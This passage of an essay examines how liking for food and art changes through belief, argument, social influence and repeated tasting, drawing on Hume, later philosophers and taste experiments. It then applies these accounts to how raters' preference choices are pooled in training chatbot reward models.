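The model assumes that we can separate what Ben believes about the coffee from how he responds to it. This is reasonable if he is judging from a badly brewed cup or a misleading label. But suppose he has tasted the coffee itself and found it very bitter. Ana can show him a measurement, but that won't make the coffee taste less bitter to him. His liking depends on both how the coffee tastes to him and what he believes about it, and the model has only one number for both.

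Sometimes a belief seems to change the taste. Bordonaba Plou cites the philosopher Nicholas Silins, who says that learning that a beer contains vinegar changes drinkers' taste experience and not merely their evaluation of it. If that is right, a drinker may like the beer less both because he dislikes the idea of vinegar in it and because it begins to taste sour to him. We would then have to decide whether to record the change in taste in the model as a correction of his belief about sourness or as a new sensation.

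Attention raises the same difficulty. Suppose Ana tells Ben to look for a hint of orange peel in the coffee. He takes another sip, notices it and enjoys the coffee more. He may have underestimated the aroma before, so his believed aroma has gone up. He may now care more about aroma, so the weight he gives it has gone up. Or the coffee may taste different to him now that he is attending to the orange peel. All three descriptions fit his change of verdict.

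*Puzzles About Taste* (2021), a post on the blog Food and Wine Aesthetics, describes a related case. Someone enjoys a wine, drinks a much better one, and returns to the first once their palate has had time to recover. They now enjoy the first wine less. The blogger is inclined to say that it really tastes different, less vibrant and with weaker flavours, because the drinker's judgement has influenced the taste. The blogger says the same about an adult who enjoys broccoli after disliking it as a child, but in another case is inclined, without being sure, to think that only the attitude has changed. These are one person's impressions, and they depend on comparing a present taste with a remembered one. But they show how hard it can be to tell, even in one's own case, whether the taste has changed or only one's response to it.

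The model also adds up the features separately, which is too simple for much real food. Ben might enjoy bitterness in a coffee with a strong aroma and dislike the same bitterness in one with a weak aroma. His weight for bitterness would then depend on the aroma, so correcting his belief about the aroma could change how he responds to the bitterness. An observer using the simple model would think that his taste had changed when he had only learned a fact.

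In these cases, it is hard to tell discovering a liking from acquiring one. If Ben could have noticed the orange peel all along, he is like David, who missed the point of the film, and he has discovered that he likes the coffee. If he had to learn a new way of tasting before he could notice it, he is closer to Leo after his twenty meals of sushi, and it is more natural to say that his taste has changed.

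## How argument, experience and other people change liking

People who argue about taste often use facts about a thing to change how someone responds to it, as Ana does when she tells Ben to look for orange peel in his coffee. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic attempt to say how far facts can settle such disputes.

### The key in the cask

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a large cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also likes it but notices a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key tied to a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

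The key settles a dispute about what was in the wine. The two men had detected something the others missed, and Hume adds that they would have had the better palates even if nobody had emptied the cask. But the key does not show that a trace of iron makes a wine worse, since someone could taste the iron and like it.

Hume explains how to answer a bad critic. You first get him to accept a general principle about what pleases people, using examples that please him too. You then show that the principle applies to the disputed work, which left him unmoved. He has to conclude that he lacks the delicacy to notice what others notice. With wine, this would mean giving one of the mockers a drink that tastes strongly of iron. If he grimaces, he disliked iron all along and failed to detect it in the cask. If he enjoys it, the argument won't persuade him. So Hume's method can correct someone who already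 has the relevant like or dislike, but it can't give him a new one.

Hume requires five qualities of a true judge: delicacy, good sense, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of the judges who have all five. Such people are hard to identify, but Hume thinks that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. A man with a fever would not insist that his palate is reliable. Someone who has read a poem once in a hurry, or who dislikes the author, also has a defect that other people can point out and he can often correct.

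Hume thinks some differences in taste remain even when nobody's taste is defective, and he traces them to people's temperaments and to the customs of their age and country. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person might like comedy best while another prefers tragedy. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says that no standard can decide between them. But he thinks it is a mistake to like one kind of writing and condemn all the rest. He also counts it as a real flaw if a poem describes cruelty without any sign of disapproval, even if the customs of the poet's time accepted it.

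The reader who gives up Ovid for Horace has therefore changed in temperament rather than corrected an error. Nora and Leo seem to differ in the same way if they notice the same things about sushi and neither is ill or prejudiced. But if the mere idea of raw fish has always put Leo off, Hume could say that prejudice has kept him from judging the taste. Hume also gives people less reason to refine their palates than their taste in art. He says that a delicate taste in wit or beauty is always desirable, but that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner and his friends.

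### Reasons that direct perception

Hume's method for answering the bad critic relies on general principles, but the twentieth-century philosophers Arnold Isenberg and Frank Sibley thought that critics can give good reasons without them.

In *Critical Communication* (1949), Isenberg discusses a critic who praises El Greco's painting *The Burial of Count Orgaz* for the wavelike outline of its figures. If this remark were meant to prove that the painting is good, the critic would need a rule that wavelike outlines make paintings better. Nobody believes such a rule, since plenty of bad drawings have wavy lines. Isenberg concludes that the critic is telling viewers where to look. Viewers who look there see a quality that the word "wavelike" could not have conveyed on its own. Seeing it sometimes leads them to feel as the critic does.

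Sibley made a related point about words like "graceful" and "delicate" in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). A vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and thin curves, but no list of such features proves that it is, since another vase with pale colours and thin curves might look feeble. Critics therefore point things out, try metaphors and comparisons, repeat themselves and gesture until the other person sees the delicacy. Hume similarly says that many people have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves, but can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out.

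This view explains how an argument can rationally change a verdict without proving anything. A viewer who had missed the wavelike outline gets new evidence by looking again, much as David might by rewatching the film he was too tired to follow. The view also explains why such arguments often fail, since two people can both see the outline but only one may be moved by it.

One difficulty is distinguishing a good reason from a trick, since a critic might also get someone to admire a painting by playing stirring music or pouring a second glass of wine. A defender of Isenberg could answer that a good reason draws attention to something in the work, which the viewer can still find there after the music stops. This test excludes the crudest tricks, but it is harder to apply when a suggestion changes how something looks or tastes, because someone who accepts the suggestion will seem to find what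 it describes.

### Why people argue about taste

If critics are trying to change how people see things, that may be why people argue about taste. The philosopher Peter Kivy gave a different answer in *De Gustibus* (2015), as Campuzano Gómez (2024) explains in *The Role of Arguing in Aesthetic Appreciation*. Kivy thinks we argue mainly to get someone to do something or to convince them that our belief is true and theirs is false. An argument about a film isn't normally meant to get anyone to do anything, so on this view it must aim to change a belief.

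In Kivy's example, a dentist and an accountant disagree about the Hollywood comedy *The Philadelphia Story*. The dentist praises its setting, humour, characters and plot. The accountant thinks it flatters people with inherited money at the expense of the ambitious middle class. According to Kivy, each is trying to get the other to see the facts correctly, as in any other factual dispute. He claims only that people argue as if there were facts about which films are good, so he does not need to show that such facts exist.

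This is hard to reconcile with Cova and Pain's surveys, in which few people said that only one party to a dispute about beauty is right. Campuzano Gómez has a further objection. Suppose the accountant comes to believe that the plot is amusing but still isn't amused. The dentist would hardly be satisfied, because he wanted his friend to enjoy the film as he does. Campuzano Gómez draws on Keren Gorodeisky and Eric Marcus, who hold that responding to an aesthetic reason means feeling a certain way about the object and not just believing something about it. If they are right, Kivy has left out a third reason for arguing, which is to change how someone responds. The objection works less well for the accountant's side, because he is complaining about the film's view of social class and might be content if the dentist simply agreed.

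In *Disputing Taste*, Dominic McIver Lopes, another philosopher of art, says he thinks a theory of these disputes must explain three facts besides faultlessness. The disputes are about objects, even though they express attitudes. They can go on for a long time, with people offering and withdrawing reasons. They also help to form and regulate aesthetic practices. Lopes compares two views of what people gain from such disputes. They might be looking for others who share their preferences, which would suit relativism, or they might be coordinating their language and concepts to fit a genre, which would require contextualism. On the second view, people who argue over whether pineapple ruins a pizza may be working out what a pizza ought to be.

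Lopes thinks the evidence on balance favours the second view. That view explains well why people who share a practice, such as film critics or bakers, often argue at length. But two strangers who disagree once about an oyster have no genre to maintain, and they seem at least as interested in whether the other person likes it.

Chen (2011), in *Matters of Taste Are Not "Mere Matters of Taste"*, offers an explanation of why people argue about food without much hope of success, even if they think there is a right answer. On this account, the goal of an argument is to reach a shared conclusion without taking for granted what the other person denies. People can seldom do this in disputes about food, so they stop trying hard, as a tennis player might when she is sure to lose, though they do nothing wrong by continuing. An absolutist can accept all of this, but it only explains why Nora doesn't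 bother to defend her opinion carefully, not why she should remain confident of it.

### Taking another person's word

People who want to know whether a chili contains pork can ask someone reliable. But even when many people say that a dish is delicious, their word seems a poor reason for someone else to conclude that it is. If verdicts on food were ordinary factual beliefs, asking someone reliable would be the easiest way to settle disputes about them too.

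Campuzano Gómez quotes a description of this contrast that originated with the philosopher Robert Hopkins. If several people disagree with you about a matter of fact, that can be reason enough to adopt their view. If they disagree with you about a work of art, you may have reason to be less confident, but you should look at the work again rather than adopt their view. This contrast concerns what people have reason to believe, whereas the acquaintance requirement concerns what they may say.

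Subjectivists think that the truth about taste depends on people's own tastes or interests. On their view, my reasons for calling a food delicious come from my own experience of eating it. A critic can describe her experience, but her description doesn't give me that experience, and my palate may differ from hers.

Chen replies that people can resist even reliable testimony because they value being true to their own likes and reactions, which Chen calls gustatory authenticity. A reliable critic gives you a reason to believe that a dish is delicious, but this value makes you reluctant to take the critic's word. If so, your reluctance doesn't show that deliciousness depends on your taste. Chen thinks this also fits people's experience, because they often feel torn when a good critic praises something they dislike.

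The reply works best for someone who has tried the dish and disliked it. It is less clear how it applies to MacFarlane's fried rattlesnake, which you have never eaten, because you have no reaction yet that accepting the critic's word would go against. Chen could say that being authentic includes forming your opinions by tasting things yourself. But this would not explain why people value first-hand experience so much more for food than for geography. A subjectivist can answer that the truth depends on them only in the case of food.

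Both sides can accept that testimony about food is useful. If a friend with a palate like yours recommends the rattlesnake, you have good reason to order it and to expect to enjoy it. A subjectivist can accept this because the expectation is a prediction about your own response.

Chen makes a more positive case against subjectivism from the way people acquire tastes. We sometimes dismiss an acquired taste as "bullshit", which Chen distinguishes from calling it inauthentic. A man might train himself to enjoy an expensive whisky because his colleagues drink it. His enjoyment may be real, but he didn't acquire it because of anything good about the whisky. On Chen's view, the criticism assumes that there are reasons for finding a food delicious that don't come from anyone's interests or existing tastes. A subjectivist could answer that we are criticising the man's motives, and that we wouldn't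 object if he had come to like the whisky just by drinking it. The two sides would still disagree about whether, in that case, the whisky gave him a reason to like it or only caused him to.

### Vinegar in the beer

Someone who gives a new verdict after an argument or a recommendation may only be saying what others want to hear. If he is sincere, he may have a new belief, a more pleasant experience at that moment, or a new evaluative disposition, which should still show later without prompting. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by varying when they give people information and how long they wait before retesting.

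In *Try it, you'll like it*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) asked pub customers to compare regular beer with "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, a second learned about it before tasting, and a third immediately after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

Among people who never learned about the vinegar, about 60 per cent preferred the MIT brew, the beer with vinegar added. Yet when the experimenters asked a separate group how adding vinegar would affect the taste of beer, 80 per cent expected plain beer to taste better. Compared with people who never knew, those who learned about the vinegar before tasting were much less likely to prefer the MIT brew, while those who learned afterwards were only slightly less likely to prefer it.

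The last two groups had the same information when they gave their answers. If people had just marked the beer down for containing vinegar, or had wanted to give a respectable answer, it should not have mattered much when they learned about the vinegar. The result suggests that the belief changed what people experienced as they drank. This supports Silins's claim about beer and vinegar, though it doesn't show whether the beer tasted more sour or just less pleasant. The experiment provides no evidence of a lasting change, since nobody drank the beer again later.

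Williams (2007) argues in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception* that the result has other possible explanations. People who expected to dislike the vinegar may have swallowed quickly or paid less attention to the taste. The name "MIT brew" may also have sounded promising next to "Budweiser" to people who didn't know the brew was Budweiser with vinegar in it.

Williams tried to avoid the second problem with a free lemonade stand beside a cycle path in Somerville, Massachusetts. Passers-by tasted regular lemonade and a slightly diluted version, both described only as "samples of lemonade". The analysis included 75 people. Of those who never learned the difference, 50 per cent preferred the diluted sample, compared with 54 per cent of those who learned it before tasting and 60 per cent of those who learned it afterwards. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

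This is weak evidence against the beer study, because each group had only about 25 people and the information was much less off-putting. Someone who stops for a drink on a hot day may be happy to hear that it contains more water. But the result does show that telling people what is in a drink doesn't always change how much they like it.

### The price of wine

A drinker's report might still differ from what he experiences. Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, tried to check this by scanning twenty people's brains as they drank. The drinkers thought they were tasting five Cabernet Sauvignons, identified only by price, but there were really three. The experimenters served one at its true price of $5 and again at $45, and another at its true price of $90 and again at $10. The third cost $35. They told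 the drinkers the study was about how the length of tasting affects flavour.

People rated the same wine higher when they thought it cost more, though they did not say it tasted more intense. According to Stanford News' *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008), they also reported tasting five different wines. At the higher prices, brain scans showed more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is more active when people report pleasure. If people had only been saying what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear, there would be no obvious reason for this difference.

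The price therefore seems to have changed the drinkers' momentary enjoyment by changing what they believed about the wine. Eight weeks later, the same people tasted the wines without prices and reported no differences among them. This shows that the prices, not the wines, had produced the differences in the first session. It does not show whether the effect of price had worn off, because the drinkers had tasted the "$45" wine at $5 too, and any lasting effects of the two prices might have cancelled out.

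*How context alters value* (Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with 30 people and identical wines. The average rating was 4.19 when the label said €3 and 5.21 when it said €18. A week after the scans, the same people rated the wine 5.03 when they saw no price. The low price had therefore lowered ratings more than the high price had raised them. It made no difference whether people had to pay for what they drank.

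More recent studies of labels have had mixed results. In *Label Information About Fermentation Processing Affects Consumers' Sensory and Hedonic Judgements* (2026), people gave coffee an average rating of 7.0 when its bag didn't mention fermentation and 6.4 when the bag was marked "fermentation". They also rated the coffee marked "fermentation" as less sweet and more acidic, at 6.3 for acidity compared with 4.6. So labels can affect the qualities people report tasting as well as how much they like the coffee. As with Ben's orange peel, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the belief or the sensation had changed.

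The soup experiment in *Sensory and Cognitive Modulation of Saltiness Processing in Everyday Food* (2026) found no significant effect of packaging on how salty or pleasant people found the soup. *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels* (2026) explains that people's ratings usually move towards what they expect, but if the food is obviously very different from its label, they may like it less than they would have without one. Praising a dish too highly can therefore make it harder for a friend to enjoy.

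### What other people think

Prices and labels give people information about a product, but other people's ratings show only how others respond, so they test more directly whether liking can spread. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, asked 14 young men to rate the attractiveness of 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most of the ratings, each man saw a computer-generated number that he believed was the average rating from several hundred other men. This number was two or three points higher than his own rating for about 30 faces, and two or three points lower for about 30 others.

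Half an hour later, the men rated all the faces again in a brain scanner, without seeing the group's ratings. On average, their ratings rose by 0.10 for faces that the group had supposedly rated higher and fell by 0.33 for those it had supposedly rated lower. Two brain areas that respond to rewards such as money, the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, were also more active for the faces supposedly rated higher.

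Zaki and colleagues wanted to know whether the men had privately accepted the group's opinion or were only complying with it. They reasoned that social pressure might change what people say, but not the activity in brain areas that track how much they value something. The change in that activity is good evidence that more than the men's reports had changed, but it is less clear what else did. A man might have enjoyed looking at a face more, or he might have remembered that other men admired it and found that thought rewarding. Schmidt and colleagues warn in their wine study that similar brain activity in different tasks doesn't prove that people are going through the same psychological process.

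Studies like this can also produce an apparent effect where there is none. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, and an unusually high rating is likely to be followed by a lower one. The computer could give a much lower group rating only to faces that the participant had rated fairly highly, so those ratings would tend to fall anyway. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, demonstrated the problem with 13 students who never saw any group ratings but were told that the ratings were on the screen and invisible. When Yu and Chen analysed the results with a method used in earlier research, the students still seemed to have conformed to the group. The effect disappeared when they compared only faces that had started with similar ratings. Zaki and colleagues had also made this kind of comparison, so the problem doesn't explain their result.

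Other people's influence on liking may last only a few days. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, had Chinese students rate 280 faces on an eight-point scale and then showed them a supposed average from 200 other students. This average matched the student's own rating a quarter of the time and otherwise differed by one to three points. When the students rated the faces again, the group's opinion still had an effect on those who returned after one or three days, but there was no sign of it in those who returned after seven days or three months.

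An effect that lasts three days is more than politeness towards an experimenter, but it falls well short of a new evaluative disposition. However, the students had seen each group rating only for a moment and had no reason to care about it. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* (2024) reports that 90 minutes of training with a partner changed people's judgements in a simple visual task for up to six weeks. That task did not concern liking, but the result suggests that a friend who keeps praising sushi might influence someone for longer than a group rating on a screen.

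People also respond differently in public. In *Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity* (2023), participants saw the preferences of partners who ranked above or below them. They moved towards the higher-ranking partner's preferences more when their own answers were public, but also did so to some extent in private. So when Leo tells a table of sushi lovers that he is starting to like sushi, part of the change may be in his response to it and part only in what he is willing to say.

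### Eating it again and again

The best evidence of a lasting change in liking comes from trials in which people eat the same food many times. Most of these trials involve young children and vegetables. Researchers measure whether the children will try the food, how much they eat, and how much they say they like it, and the three results don't always match.

*To Taste or Not to Taste*, a review from 2025, describes a preschool trial in which Izumi and colleagues added particular fruits and vegetables to the menu twice a week for eight months. Compared with children at another centre, the children became more willing to try turnip, rutabaga and beet, three of the nine foods. They did not like any of the vegetables significantly more, so their attitude to tasting unfamiliar food had changed, but apparently not their response to its taste.

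In the other trial, Nekitsing and colleagues served children in the United Kingdom a weekly snack of mooli, a white radish, for ten weeks. The children ate more of it afterwards and were still eating more 24 and 36 weeks later. An effect that lasts this long looks like a new disposition. But children who hadn't received the snack also came to eat more mooli, though the increase was smaller. A child may also eat more of a food because it has become familiar, without enjoying it more.

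A trial by Havermans and Jansen comes closer to isolating a change in liking. As *A method to "gamify" exposure to vegetable flavor* (2024) summarises it, children tasted some vegetables six times with added glucose and later liked those vegetables more than others, even without the glucose. With no added sweetness left to enjoy, the children seem to have come to like the vegetables themselves, much as Ben came to mind bitterness less.

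Repetition doesn't always increase liking. *Improving Children's Diets by Introducing Fruits and Vegetables in Group-Based Settings* (2025) reviews 13 articles on repeated exposure. Most of the studies had some success, but in some the gains were moderate and did not last. In one, children did not eat more raw broccoli after trying it repeatedly, though they did when it came with a familiar sauce. In the preschool programme described in *A Food-Based Science, Technology, Engineering, Arts, and Mathematics Learning Program* (2025), children did sixteen activities with the same four familiar vegetables over ten months, and by the end they liked the vegetables less. Their teachers thought the children had grown tired of them.

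Many of these foods were new to the children, and coming to like a food as it becomes familiar is different from overcoming an established dislike. Leo has already eaten sushi many times and still finds it revolting, so familiarity alone is unlikely to help him. The trials with glucose and sauce suggest that eating it with something he already enjoys is more likely to work.

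## What a rater's choice tells an AI system

People who train AI chatbots also need verdicts on matters of taste. In *Lecture 8* of a course on how to train such systems, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Developers can check a chatbot's answer to a sum, but they have no such check for a poem, so they ask people, called raters or annotators, to choose the better output and train the system on those choices. If Nora picks one poem and Leo picks the other, the developers have to decide how to interpret the difference.

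### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works as follows.

1. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these preference comparisons to train a reward model, a separate AI system that gives any output a score.
3. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

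Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

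Suppose that 100 raters compare outputs a and b, and 60 choose a. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which makes the probability of choosing a 0.6. The gap is the same whether every rater has a 60% chance of choosing a, or 60 raters would always choose a and the other 40 would always choose b, because the formula uses only the proportion of wins.

In practice, developers may not see the split. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues note in *Beyond the Binary* (2024) that usually only one rater judges each pair, so the reward model can learn of a division of opinion only from choices on similar pairs. Some developers instead collect several judgements and keep only the majority's choice. A 60/40 split then looks the same in the data as a unanimous vote, and the formula fits the data better the wider the gap between the two scores.

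### What a 60/40 split can hide

A split can also arise because many raters have no preference. Suppose 20 per cent of raters prefer output a, and the rest like both outputs equally but have to pick one, so they guess. Half of those who guess will choose a, so output a again gets 60 per cent of the vote.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell such cases apart, however many choices there are. They also show what would help. Developers can put the same question to the same rater twice, and they can let raters say that they have no preference. For a 60/40 split, the three cases would look like this:

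| What the raters are like | Two different raters disagree | One rater answers differently the second time | Raters say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing a six times in ten | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose a and 40% always choose b | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose a and 80% guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

How often raters disagree with one another, shown in the first column of figures, is the same in every row, so it can't tell the rows apart, but the other columns differ. If raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, they have no lasting difference of taste. The calculation assumes that raters judge afresh the second time rather than repeat what they remember saying.

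Developers should respond differently in each case. If every rater wavers, developers can average the answers. If there are two camps, they might give each camp what it likes. If most raters are guessing, developers need a better question or have no reason to favour either output. Saravanan and colleagues conclude that anonymous choices alone can't justify choosing one of these responses over the others.

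### What each account makes of a choice

If the raters do form two stable camps, the philosophical accounts of taste differ on what the developers can learn from a vote for *a*.

| Account | What a rater's vote for a is | What the 40% who chose b have done | What this suggests for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | Evidence that a is better | Made a mistake, if a is better | Pool the choices |
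| Contextualism | A report about the rater's standard | Reported a different standard | Personalise, or pool among people who share a standard |
| Relativism | A verdict that is true by the rater's standard | Judged correctly by their own standard | Personalise to the user's standard |
| Expressivism | An expression of the rater's preference | Expressed the opposite preference | Keep the spread of answers, or look for a fair compromise |

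Pooling raters' choices makes most sense for an absolutist, who can treat them all as judgements about the same fact. If 101 raters are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But this depends on the raters being better than chance. Wright objected that Nora and Leo have no reason to think that their own palates reveal what is really delicious, and developers have no independent way to check raters of poetry either. If most raters overrate easy rhymes, adding more raters will only make the developers more confident of the wrong answer.

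For a contextualist, pooled choices amount to an opinion poll, which may predict what a randomly chosen reader would like but doesn't show which poem suits a particular reader. A relativist would mostly give developers the same practical advice, since both think the relevant standard varies between people. Assessor relativists add that users will judge the chatbot's poems by their own standards, so a rater's verdict is useful to the developers only to the extent that the rater's taste resembles the user's.

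An expressivist thinks the developers have nothing to estimate beyond the raters' preferences. If the developers must build one system for everybody, they are like friends choosing a restaurant together, and should ask whether their way of combining the preferences is fair.

None of the accounts requires a particular way of training. An absolutist might still give users bad poems they enjoy, and an expressivist might pool everyone's choices because separate systems cost too much. The accounts differ on whether the minority has made an error that training should remove. If the raters read the poems properly and chose sincerely, only an absolutist has a reason to say it has.

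The wording of the question matters too. "Which poem is better?" calls for a taste judgement, while "Which do you prefer?" calls for a liking report. Padmakumar and colleagues instead asked raters how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A rater could be wrong about that on any account of taste, just as Sam could be wrong about what his cat likes. They say this gave more reliable results than asking raters for their own preferences, as one would expect if the aim is to predict what a crowd prefers.

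### Extension, evidence and authority

Developers also need a reason to take notice of raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

- **Extension:** Raters apply the designers' own judgements to cases that the designers have no time to consider. If a rater's answer differs from what the designers think, they can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence:** Raters give designers a reason to believe something. It may be a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or it may be what a community thinks or prefers.
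- **Authority:** Raters give designers a reason to act, because of who the raters are. A representative group might decide what a chatbot may say, much as a small legislature would, without claiming to have found the correct answer.

The roles call for different ways of collecting choices. Coyne recommends roughly the following:

| Role | Whom to ask | A suitable question | How to combine the answers |
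|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which output best fits company policy? | The majority's answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | The majority's answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know its views | Would most people find this offensive? | Record the share who gave each answer |
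| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Use a fair procedure, which needs its own defence |

Developers often check raters by how well they agree with one another. That makes sense if there is a fact to find or a company policy to apply, but not if the raters are there to represent a population whose members differ. The researchers who trained InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, said they were aligning it to their own preferences. When choosing raters, they counted it against people if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. This is reasonable if the aim is to extend the researchers' own preferences to new cases. But a developer who used the same filter to learn about the public's taste would exclude people whose taste differed from the developer's.

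Coyne thinks the right role for raters depends partly on what makes an answer correct. If the question is about the dose of a medicine, raters should supply evidence about a fact. Whether it is offensive to repeat the words of a popular song depends on community standards, so raters should supply evidence about those standards. Coyne would mostly leave a chatbot's tone to its designers, because there is no correct tone and the chatbot is their product. But the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Although there is a fact about who won, whether the chatbot should discuss it is a separate question of democratic legitimacy.

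According to Coyne, the evidence role does not fit questions that no standard settles and on which reasonable people persistently disagree. That seems right if the evidence is meant to show which poem is really better. But a rater's choice can still be good evidence of what she and readers like her will enjoy, and every philosophical account can accept this. Coyne allows something similar for style, where raters may know more than the designers about what customers like.

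Coyne also points out that vague instructions can produce disagreement. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". If one rater followed company policy and another followed her own idea of what is helpful, they were answering different questions, like the people in Anchorage and Savannah who meant different cities by "local". The developers could not learn about differences in taste from such a split.

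### Three poems

Pooling raters' choices can give a surprising result even if every choice is sincere and every rater understands the question. Suppose raters compare three poems, A, B and C, and we know how much each rater values each poem on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rater always chooses the poem they value more.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | A, C, B |
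| 40% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | B, C, A |

A beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons and also beats C in 60 per cent. Adding these gives A 1.2 wins. C beats A in 40 per cent and B in 60 per cent, for a total of 1.0. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, for a total of 0.8. The average values are in a different order:

| Poem | Total of pairwise wins | Average value |
|---|---|---|
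| A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

A reward model trained on these comparisons gives A the highest score. The chatbot then learns to write poems like A, which 40 per cent of people find worthless, although everyone likes C almost as much as their favourite.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this is a general feature of the method. If raters compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders outputs by their average probability of beating the others. Apart from a small adjustment that does not affect the order, the scores fit best when each output's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, so an output with more wins always needs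 a higher score. For the three poems, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is which camp the rater belongs to. They also imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. If the developers pool everyone's choices, the chatbot mentions the grants less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

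Raters who know how the pooling works have a reason to misreport what they like. Suppose the 40 per cent minority pretend to rank C above B, their favourite. C's total rises to 1.4, above A's 1.2, so the chatbot learns to write poems like C. The minority then get a poem they value at 0.9 instead of one they value at 0.

The average is also open to dispute, because it assumes that one rater's 0.9 means the same as another's, and people who feel strongly about poetry might use the scale differently from people who don't. An absolutist would say that neither total measures how good the poems are. The example still shows that a poem can win because more people prefer it, even if their preference is slight and the others strongly dislike it.

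### Compromise and the choice of alternatives

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring compromises over responses that divide people, yet the compromise loses in the poem example. Whether it wins depends on the other options. Suppose we add a fourth poem, D, which everybody ranks third, just below C. A now wins 1.8 comparisons on average and C wins 2.0, so C gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. C gains more than A because everyone ranks C above D, while only 60 per cent rank A above D.

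Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the same sensitivity in opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups favoured each answer to 1,519 Pew Research Center questions, and calculated the Borda ranking of the answers. For 306 questions, they could change the ranking just by changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons, and for 136 of these a different answer came first.

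Borda count can also favour a compromise too much. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries have the higher average value, but the medium length wins slightly more comparisons, so the system learns to write summaries that nobody is keen on. Pooling counts every vote the same however much the rater cares, so it gives too much weight to the last group's mild preference, as it did to the majority's slight preference for A over C in the poem example.

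### What developers need to know about raters

Anonymous choices can't correct these errors. Suppose all the raters value C at 0.1 rather than 0.9. Their rankings stay the same, so they make the same choices, but C's average value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and C becomes the worst poem by that measure. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no amount of data is enough to learn the ranking by average value without any information about who made which choice. Their result also covers raters who sometimes waver.

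How consistently a rater chooses one option over another can reveal how strongly they prefer it. Suppose that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the value they place on each option as its score. Someone who values A at 1 and C at 0.9 then chooses A over C only 52 per cent of the time, while someone who values them at 0 and 0.9 chooses C 71 per cent of the time. The totals become 1.19 for C, 0.98 for A and 0.84 for B, and the reward model gives C the highest score after all. So the pooled result depends on how consistently people choose as well as on what they like.

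Developers who can ask the same person repeatedly can use that person's wavering to estimate the size of each preference. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats this takes. If Δ is the smallest difference in average value between any two systems in a ranking, their best methods need a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ), while a simpler method needs a number proportional to 1/Δ². Their result assumes that each rater's wavering follows the Bradley–Terry formula. It would not help with raters who always choose their favourite, because those raters' answers never show how close the second choice came.

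Developers rarely have such data. Aiyer and Shao note that in an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

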